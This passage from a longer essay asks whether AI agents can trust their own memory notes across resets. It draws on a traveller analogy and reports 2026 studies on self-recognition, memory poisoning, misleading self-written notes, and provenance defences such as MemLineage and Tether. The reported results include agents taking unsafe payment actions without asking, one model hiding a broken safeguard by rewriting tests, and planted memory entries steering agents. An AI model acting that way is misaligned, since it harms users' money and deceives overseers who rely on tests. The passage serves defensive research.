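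Bai and colleagues also asked the models to pick each text's author from a list of all ten candidates. The models were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of their answers named a model from the GPT or Claude families, though those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts. The models' explanations suggest that they associated good writing with those families. One model ruled out GPT-5 on the grounds that it hadn't been released yet. A model's training texts mostly predate it, so it may have learned more about how older models write than about how it writes itself.

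The traveller could do better by copying out the sentence this morning and comparing the two versions. A model could likewise write a new text on the same subject and look for similarities. Bai and colleagues asked models to judge each text on its own, so their results may underestimate what a more careful procedure could achieve. They also tested models from 2025, and later ones may do better.

There is evidence that a model can react differently to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about the next word while reading answers to the same 20 questions. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. One model, which they tested further, still showed this difference when they presented the text as a user's words or removed all conversation markers, which made the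 text more like a stored note. The effect was close to zero in the smallest models and grew with size. It was also missing in a version of the model that had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

G. and Lindsey trace part of this effect to surprise. As a model reads, it registers how unexpected each word is given its predictions, and the words it wrote itself tend to be ones it would have predicted. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for surprise, the model's predictions about what came next became less certain.

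Surprise isn't always a good guide to authorship, though. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared news summaries written by models with summaries written by people, and the human summaries tended to be less surprising to one of the models, Ministral, than its own. The same study trained a separate program to recognise a model's own text from its activations, the numbers inside the model as it reads, and the program could detect the relevant signals in nearly every layer. But a model reading its notes alone, without an outside program to examine its activations, may not be able to use those signals.

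### What a reset removes

Models have another way to recognise their own words during a session. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked several versions of Claude to say the first word that came to mind when they read a sentence, but forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". The model typically replied that the word was an accident when asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say it.

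To find out how the models knew, Lindsey altered their activations before the forced answer, inserting the pattern that normally goes with the idea of bread. The model was then more likely to accept "bread" as its intended answer, and sometimes invented a reason for thinking of the word. Inserting the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect, so the model was apparently comparing the word with a trace of what it had been about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, but Lindsey describes introspective abilities of this kind as "highly unreliable".

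G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in a version of Llama. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, this model has usually chosen a food before it writes a word. The researchers sometimes started its answer with "Haggis is", then asked it to judge whether someone had inserted the opening. In five subject areas where such insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone had. The researchers then replaced its internal record of the question with the record left by a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four of the areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. They could also reverse the method to make the model judge that someone had inserted openings it had chosen freely. This explicit judgement didn't rely on the signal for surprise, so the two kinds of recognition seem to work separately.

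The traveller has the same advantage on the day she writes an entry. If the keeper alters it at noon, she may notice at six, because she remembers walking to well 2. By the next morning she has forgotten the walk and has only the page. A model that starts a new session with only its stored notes has likewise lost the trace of what it meant to write. High detection rates within a session are therefore weak evidence that an agent will recognise its own notes after a reset.

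The agent can still ask whether a note is the sort of thing it would have written. This works fairly well for style, which depends on habits that survive the reset, but not for what the agent learned from the world. The traveller can tell that she would record a test in two short sentences, but she can't work out from her habits which well she tested or whether the strip was clear, which is what she wants to learn from the entry. An entry as short as "I tested well 3. The water is safe" also gives her very little style to judge.

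### Imitators and copies

Style helps identify who wrote a note only if the other possible authors write differently. The table shows what the traveller would find by comparing an entry with her usual style.

| How the entry came about | What she would probably find | Whether she would be misled |
|---|---|---|
| She wrote it in her usual way. | A match | No |
| She wrote it in a hurry with an injured hand. | No match | Yes, she would reject her own entry. |
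| A guest wrote it in his own way. | No match | No |
| A guest studied her notebook and imitated it. | A match | Yes, she would accept his entry. |
| She wrote it, and the keeper changed one digit. | A match | Yes, she would take it for authentic. |

A forger who has the notebook has plenty of examples to copy. In the kidnapping study, Stille and colleagues copied participants' habits on a small scale, putting the false marks near the ends of the line if a participant tended to mark there. Prose style can be just as easy to copy if the reader relies on a few obvious features. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) describes research on models that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Words such as "delve" and "crucial" can lead them to mistake human writing for a machine's, while contractions and colloquial language can make a machine's writing pass as human. The models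 sometimes reach the right answer for the wrong reason, so a good record on ordinary texts doesn't show that they would detect a deliberate imitation.

Suppose the traveller recognises 90 per cent of her own entries, but the hostile writer's imitations fool her 30 per cent of the time. If she starts at even odds that she wrote an entry, a matching style raises that probability to 75 per cent. After reading "safe", her credence that the water is safe is then 0.86, below the 0.9 she needs before drinking. A mismatch lowers the probability that she wrote the entry to 12.5 per cent, and her credence after reading "safe" is then only 0.46. So she learns more from a mismatch than from a match. She learns less from a match as the hostile writer gets better at imitating her, and nothing once his imitations fool her as often as she recognises her own entries.

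A forger who changes only a digit in a note doesn't have to imitate its author. A single digit shows hardly any style, and the rest of the line really is in her handwriting. The better she is at recognising her own writing, the more confidently she will accept the altered line.

For an AI agent, the most convincing imitator is another copy of the same model. Two copies with the same training and instructions write alike, so neither can use style to tell its own notes from the other's. This may be harmless if the other copy was doing the same job honestly, although the agent could still take that copy's "I" to mean itself. But copies can have different information and instructions. Someone who wants to mislead the agent could ask a copy to write that well 3 is safe, and the false note would match the agent's style without any deliberate imitation.

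The agent might even find the copy's note more familiar than one of its own. When G. and Lindsey had a model write text in one role, such as a pirate, and read it in another, its next-word predictions were less certain than when the roles matched. An agent that writes notes under one set of instructions and reads them under another could therefore doubt its own notes, yet accept a note from a copy whose instructions happened to match its current ones.

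People who run several copies of a model could deliberately make them differ. *LLM Self-Recognition* also tested whether a program could tell apart texts by two versions of one model after researchers shifted each version's activations in a different direction. The resulting trace is closer to a signature than to natural style, and it helps only if an attacker can't shift another copy's activations in the same way.

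## How AI agents use stored notes, and what records of origin add

An AI agent that can't recognise its own notes by their style might rely on a record of where each note came from. The benefit would depend partly on how the agent already treats notes. Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models readily follow stored notes, and that notes they wrote themselves can mislead them badly.

### Outdated notes

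A model that trusts its notes as Burge's Acceptance Principle allows will follow an outdated note until it meets a reason not to. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted as a model learns). In 150 scenarios, the model had to pick one of three options, such as which airline to book for a user who asked for the usual one, and could identify the right one only from a stored note. When the note named an airline the user had since stopped using, the models followed it in 92 to 100 per cent of cases.

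The models had no sign that the note was out of date, and without it they did little better than guess, so this result alone doesn't show that they are gullible. The traveller would probably follow her notebook too if she had to drink from one of three wells and it recommended one of them. She could do that without believing the note, and the test can't show whether the models believed theirs or only followed it.

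In a separate set of 150 scenarios, the models also had current evidence. For example, a dated calendar entry showed that a meeting was in Room B, while an old note put it in Room A. With no note, every model chose correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. A plainly outdated note misled the smallest model in 19 per cent of cases and the others almost never. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note more convincing in stages, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. At the last stage, the smallest model followed the note 63 per cent of the time, and the largest followed it every time.

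They tested all sixteen combinations of four features to find out which ones mattered. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the rate at which a model followed the outdated note, averaged over the settings of the other three features.

| Change to the outdated note | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the label that marked it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
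| Dating it later than the current evidence | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Giving it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placing it before the current evidence | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A note's claimed date influenced the larger models much more than who had written it. Dating the note one day after the calendar entry produced most of the effect, and later dates added little. The larger models read the dates correctly, and preferring newer information is usually sensible. But the date was part of the note, and anyone who can write a false note can put a false date on it. Keeping the label on the note removed the effect of the newer date.

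The models didn't favour an item because it was labelled a memory. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong item under different labels, the smallest model followed it 31 per cent of the time as a memory and 62 per cent as a document. The largest showed no significant difference between the labels. This lack of preference for memory looks a little like Hedden's Impartiality, although the label "memory" doesn't show that the model wrote the note itself.

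Attaching a source and a date to each item raised accuracy from below 50 per cent to 79 and 72 per cent for the two smaller models, and from about 40 per cent to 90 and 95 per cent for the two larger ones. Removing the outdated note before the model saw it worked better, giving every model an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, but this requires knowing which note is outdated.

Even the largest of these models is small by the standards of 2026, so applying the figures to the strongest models would be risky. Size had no consistent effect, as the larger models were better at ignoring a plain, outdated note but worse at ignoring one with a false date. The models were also trained separately and differed in more than size. Three Llama models followed outdated notes in 46, 96 and 100 per cent of cases when they had no other information, but the smallest didn't share the smallest Qwen model's tendency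 to favour whatever came first. All the models read a fixed description of the calendar entry and couldn't look anything up.

### Authentic notes that mislead

Hu and Ramachandran supplied the notes in their tests, whereas Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, let agents write their own. They gave each agent a harmless chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "go ahead, no need to check with me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note to help it in future sessions.

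In a new session, the agent received the note and a task with much more at stake. In one case, a user asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to apply the settings for a month's supplier payments, which totaled about $1.2 million. The settings sent the money to an unverified account. Without a note, the agent raised the problem in all ten attempts. With its note from the earlier chore that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", it applied the settings without comment in all ten.

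Across 300 similar scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had rates of unsafe actions below 1 per cent without notes. With notes, the rate rose to 66 to 81 per cent for Sonnet and 35 to 58 per cent for Opus, depending on the type of task. Liang and colleagues also tested newer models on the 200 scenarios in which the agent could have asked the user. Some agents received the full transcript of the chore instead of a note. The table averages the rates for everyday and coding tasks.

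| Model | Unsafe actions with no memory | With the transcript | With its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | under 1% | 2% | 5% |

The newer models did better, and Fable 5 was by far the safest, but notes made all of them less safe. Notes also made GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, less safe. Across four sets of tasks, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 7–35 per cent to 29–49 per cent when it was given notes recording that a user had once asked for speed.

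Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. An agent may write a note that covers more situations than the user had in mind, or it may apply a note to situations the note doesn't cover. A transcript records the original situation, so any mistake it causes must come from how the agent reads it.

Both kinds of mistake seem to occur. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how much permission each of 599 notes gave, on a five-level scale from one action on one occasion to any irreversible action that affects other people. It rated 93 per cent of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. But narrower wording would not have solved the problem, because in one comparison, notes in the lower and middle part of the scale still led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest notes.

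The traveller could make the first mistake without any dishonesty. Suppose the keeper tells her at lunch that she may help herself to the bread, and that evening she writes, "I may take what I like from the kitchen." The next morning she could prove that the line was in her handwriting and that nobody had changed it, but it would still be false.

A note can also be correct about the cases it came from but misleading in a new one. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions on software with outdated tests, where the right repair was to update the test. They then encountered a correct test that was failing because a safeguard, such as a rule about who may delete files, was broken. Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault by changing the test in 82 per cent of cases when it had its own notes, compared with 3 per cent without memory and under 1 per cent with transcripts. With notes, the rate rose from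 5 to 41 per cent for Opus 4.8 and from 0 to 5 per cent for Fable 5. Most of the altered tests defined the faulty result as correct.

The experiments show that an authentic, honestly written note can make an agent's decisions much worse than having no note. These rates don't measure how often notes cause trouble in ordinary use, because Liang and colleagues scripted the chores and chose later tasks to which the notes should not apply. The agents also received their one note automatically, whereas an agent in regular use would have to find it among many others.

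These agents had written the notes themselves, so confirming authorship would not have helped them. When the traveller was certain she had written an entry, her credence of 0.957 depended on her low error rates. An agent that usually overstates things in its notes has higher error rates, and proving that it wrote them doesn't lower those rates. Ding and colleagues therefore treat an entry's scope, meaning the users, tasks, tools and times it applies to, as a separate property from its provenance. For example, the traveller's line about the kitchen has the wrong scope even though its provenance is perfect.

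### Tracing an entry to its source

Outsiders can also plant false entries. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents without defences got 91 to 97 per cent of tasks right when nobody had interfered. Planted entries moved their answers to the attacker's target in 55 to 67 per cent of cases, and were more effective when they arrived through other agents or software tool results than through a user's messages. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), planted entries affected every memory system tested, though to very different degrees, and generally had less effect when they arrived halfway through a task. Success rates from different studies may not be comparable. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) separates how often a planted instruction reaches the store from how often it changes the agent's behaviour once it is there. If each happened half the time, a quarter of attempts would succeed.

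One response is to attach a record of origin to every entry. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that does this with digital signatures. The writer's software uses a private key to compute a signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody changes even one character of the text afterwards, the check fails. In MemLineage, the signature covers the text, the writer's name, the time, a trust level and a list of the earlier entries the new one drew on, which Ouyang and Hou call its parents.

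The system also adds each entry to a log that nobody can shorten unnoticed. Deleting an entry leaves a marker with the reason for the deletion. If the traveller's notebook worked like this and she tore out the page about well 3 being foul in annoyance, the next morning she would find a record that a page was missing.

The parent links matter because a signature doesn't reveal where the writer got the information. Suppose a guest leaves an AI assistant a letter claiming that well 3 is safe, and the assistant summarises it as "Well 3 is safe" and signs the summary. The signature is perfectly valid, but the claim is still only the guest's. MemLineage gives each source a trust number, where 0 means trusted and 3 means that the material came from outside. It also gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new entry. The new entry takes the worst number among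 its influential parents:

**T(entry) = the largest T(parent) among parents with weight above τ**

Here T is the trust number and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. If the letter has a trust number of 3 and a weight above τ, the summary also gets a 3. A summary of that summary gets a 3 too, however many sessions later the agent writes it, as long as the weight at every step is above τ.

MemLineage lets an agent use outside material to answer questions but restricts sensitive actions, such as sending money or running code. The agent may take a payee's name from a trusted source's invoice, but not from an unknown document. If it tries to pay someone named in an unknown document, the system can refuse, ask the user, or substitute the name on the invoice. This resembles the distinction between what the traveller may believe and what she may do. She might tell another guest that the notebook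 lists well 3 as safe, but refuse to drink from the well herself.

Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of attack in a scripted simulation. With no defence, all three succeeded. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which the attacker had no recognised key, because in the other two the false entry carried the agent's own valid signature. The full system stopped all three attacks and allowed all four harmless tasks. The simulation shows that the rules work as intended when the links are correct, but it didn't use a live model to make decisions.

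The MemLineage paper also reports smaller tests with live models. One model took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as about 16 per cent. Another test gave six banking tasks to an agent set to trust outside instructions. The attack succeeded in all six tasks both without a defence and with signatures alone, but in none with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six tasks when the system only refused the bad payments, and four when it replaced the attacker's details with trusted ones.

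MemLineage adds little delay. Signing and storing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight entries took about 0.7, while a large model typically needs 100 to 1,000 milliseconds to respond. Its larger drawback is that it blocks some legitimate actions. In 13 simulated tasks that mixed trusted and outside material, it allowed nine legitimate actions and blocked four. A cruder rule, which refused every sensitive action whenever outside material was present, blocked all 13. Someone also has to label the sources. The researchers supplied those labels in the banking tests, but a real bank's software would have to provide them.

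The system also depends on complete records. If an entry has no recorded parent above the threshold, MemLineage trusts it by default, so an agent that writes a summary without listing its source turns an outsider's claim into a trusted one. Long chains can have the same result. Suppose a second model estimates the weights, which start at 0.9 and fall by 30 per cent at each step. If the threshold is 0.3, the warning disappears at the fifth link, where the weight is about 0.22.

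Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents. This closes the gap but also blocks a harmless reminder that the user stored directly. The default setting is much like anti-reductionism, and the strict one is much like reductionism.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that somebody signed this exact text with a particular private key. The traveller can conclude that she wrote an entry only if she also believes that nobody else could have used her key. She can conclude that the water is safe only if she believes that her test was sound and that the well hasn't changed since.

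Suppose she carries a small device that signs pages and checks signatures. The table shows how it would respond to several kinds of trouble.

| What happened | Result of the signature check | What might reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper changed "well 2" to "well 3" after she signed. | Fails | The check itself |
| A guest switched her water samples before the test. | Passes | A new test |
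| A thief used her key to sign a false entry. | Passes | News of the theft, or a mismatch with other evidence |
| The well went bad a week later. | Passes | The date, or a new test |
| She shortened "A guest says well 3 is safe" to "Well 3 is safe". | Passes | A link to the guest's own note |
| The keeper tore out a signed page. | No page to check | A log of all the pages |

The deceived writer is the hardest of these to guard against. If a guest switched the samples, the traveller sincerely wrote a false note, her key was safe and nobody changed her words. Her signature protects the false note from tampering just as it would a true one, and might even make her more confident in it the next morning. Parent links would help only if they recorded that the guest had handled the bottles.

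If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the hostile writer stole her key and signed an entry with it, her credence after reading "safe" is 0.938, not much below the 0.957 she would have if she were certain she had signed it herself. A signature is therefore much better evidence of authorship than handwriting or style, provided that theft is rare. Unlike style, it can also distinguish two copies of the same model, because they can have different keys.

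A resetting agent has particular difficulty storing a private key safely. A person with an ordinary memory can protect the key with a passphrase, but the traveller would forget any passphrase she chose yesterday. If she writes the passphrase in the notebook, anyone who can open the notebook can sign as her, and the signature adds almost nothing. So the private key has to be somewhere that a person with access to the notebook can't reach. Anyone may read the public key, but if the keeper can replace it with his own, the device will accept his signatures and reject hers. To prevent this, she might have her public key engraved on a bracelet that she never takes off.

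An AI agent has nowhere of its own to keep signing keys, so the software around it has to protect them. In MemLineage the host program can hold the keys, and Ouyang and Hou assume that attackers can't read private keys or alter the program. Someone who took over the host could sign anything, but under these assumptions a valid signature shows that the program accepted the text as the agent's. It doesn't show that the agent reached its conclusion for good reasons, or that nobody tricked it into writing the note.

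Signatures of this kind are still unusual. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering. Across 435 works on persistent agents, Ding and colleagues also found much more attention to storing and finding information than to controlling or repairing it.

The review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues also distinguishes what influences a conclusion from what supports it. A false note can cause an agent to act without giving it a good reason to. So even with a complete list of the sources an entry was derived from, the agent still has to judge whether they justify what the entry claims.

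### Checking an entry's support when it is written

The best time to make that judgement is probably the evening before, while the traveller can still compare her sentence with the strip.

An agent can check whether a note still names the source of its claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests what memory software stores when it is given a claim from a source with little authority. If the software drops the source or the uncertainty and records the claim as a plain fact, the test counts this as an upgrade in authority, whether or not the claim is true. For example, changing "A guest says well 3 is safe" to "Well 3 is safe" would count. Such a change does more damage to an agent whose memory resets than to a person who might later remember the guest.

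Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, took 400 entries that language models had written from long conversations and checked whether the conversations supported every claim. The passages the models cited as evidence were inadequate for 42.5 per cent of the entries in one collection and 51 per cent in the other. When Liu and Zhao searched earlier parts of the conversations, they found enough support for about 60 per cent of these entries. Roughly a fifth of all the entries still lacked enough support.

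One unsupported entry stated that a woman was actively building a sports academy with her friends' support. In the conversation, she hoped to set up an academy, and a separate passage described her friends as supportive, but nobody had said that she had started or that her friends were helping. A reader who looked up the citations might well find both passages and accept the entry.

Models were poor at catching such entries. Of the 391 entries with a clear verdict, 80 per cent had support. Using the most thorough of three procedures, three models accepted 91 to 97 per cent of the supported entries, but also 59 to 89 per cent of the unsupported ones. On those figures, passing the check raises the probability that an entry had support only from 80 per cent to between 82 and 86 per cent.

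Asking models to check more details can make them reject valid entries. When Liu and Zhao had the models verify four additional details, all of them true, one model's acceptance of valid entries fell from 93 to 3 per cent, another's fell from 97 to 36 per cent, and the third's hardly changed. Such rejections are harmful because, on questions that needed a particular entry, removing it raised the failure rate by at least 93 percentage points, about as much as replacing it with a distorted version.

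One check at the start is also not enough if the agent keeps rewriting its notes. Liu and Zhao tracked entries through repeated rounds of merging and rewriting. By the fourth round, one model had changed the timing of events in 70 per cent of entries, up from 8 per cent at first, and the degree of certainty expressed in 78 per cent, up from 16. Other things also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. Still, an agent would be wise to keep its original notes instead of replacing them with rewritten versions.

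### Recording what an entry depends on

An entry can have good support when its author writes it and lose that support later. Suppose the traveller tests well 3 with strips from a new box and records that the water is safe. Three weeks later the keeper tells her that the whole box was faulty, and she writes this on another page without linking the two entries. If she then looks up only well 3, she will read an authentic, carefully written entry that she no longer has good reason to believe.

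*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated agents that had to decide whether to publish items such as software libraries. A library might pass a check because a component it used had passed, and the component might have passed because a certain signing key was valid. Later a user would mention that someone had revoked the key, without saying what depended on it. An agent whose memory held only separate facts still published 62 per cent of the items that had failed in this indirect way, relying on notes that were true when it wrote them.

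The Tether system adds to each verdict a list of the items it depends on. When the agent next looks up the verdict, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If any item it reaches has failed or has a newer version, Tether presents the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. The agent using Tether published only 0.3 per cent of the indirectly failing items and needed 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

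It seems right to mark a verdict as unsettled rather than false, because the news about the box of strips, like the scraped paper, doesn't show that the water is foul. The traveller can connect an entry with the news if it names the box. With only the result recorded, she would have to guess which of her old tests used those strips.

Simpler remedies require more checks or work less well. Treating every old verdict as unsettled after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32 per cent more checks. An agent with ordinary notes still published 25 per cent of the indirectly failing items when it could see its whole store, both when writing and when reading. It had all the relevant facts but often didn't connect them.

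Tether's good result came from conversations in which the user mentioned the dependencies when asking for the check. The agent published 9 per cent of the indirectly failing items when users mentioned the dependencies in an earlier session, and 22 per cent when they mentioned them in a later one. A weaker model, which often failed to record dependencies or failures, published 30 per cent even in the easier conversations, though it published 78 per cent without Tether. Nearly all the errors in the harder conversations came from links that nobody had recorded, which an agent can't see when it reads its notes. For an agent that must not publish even one failing item, Wang and colleagues recommend checking everything whenever the links may be incomplete.
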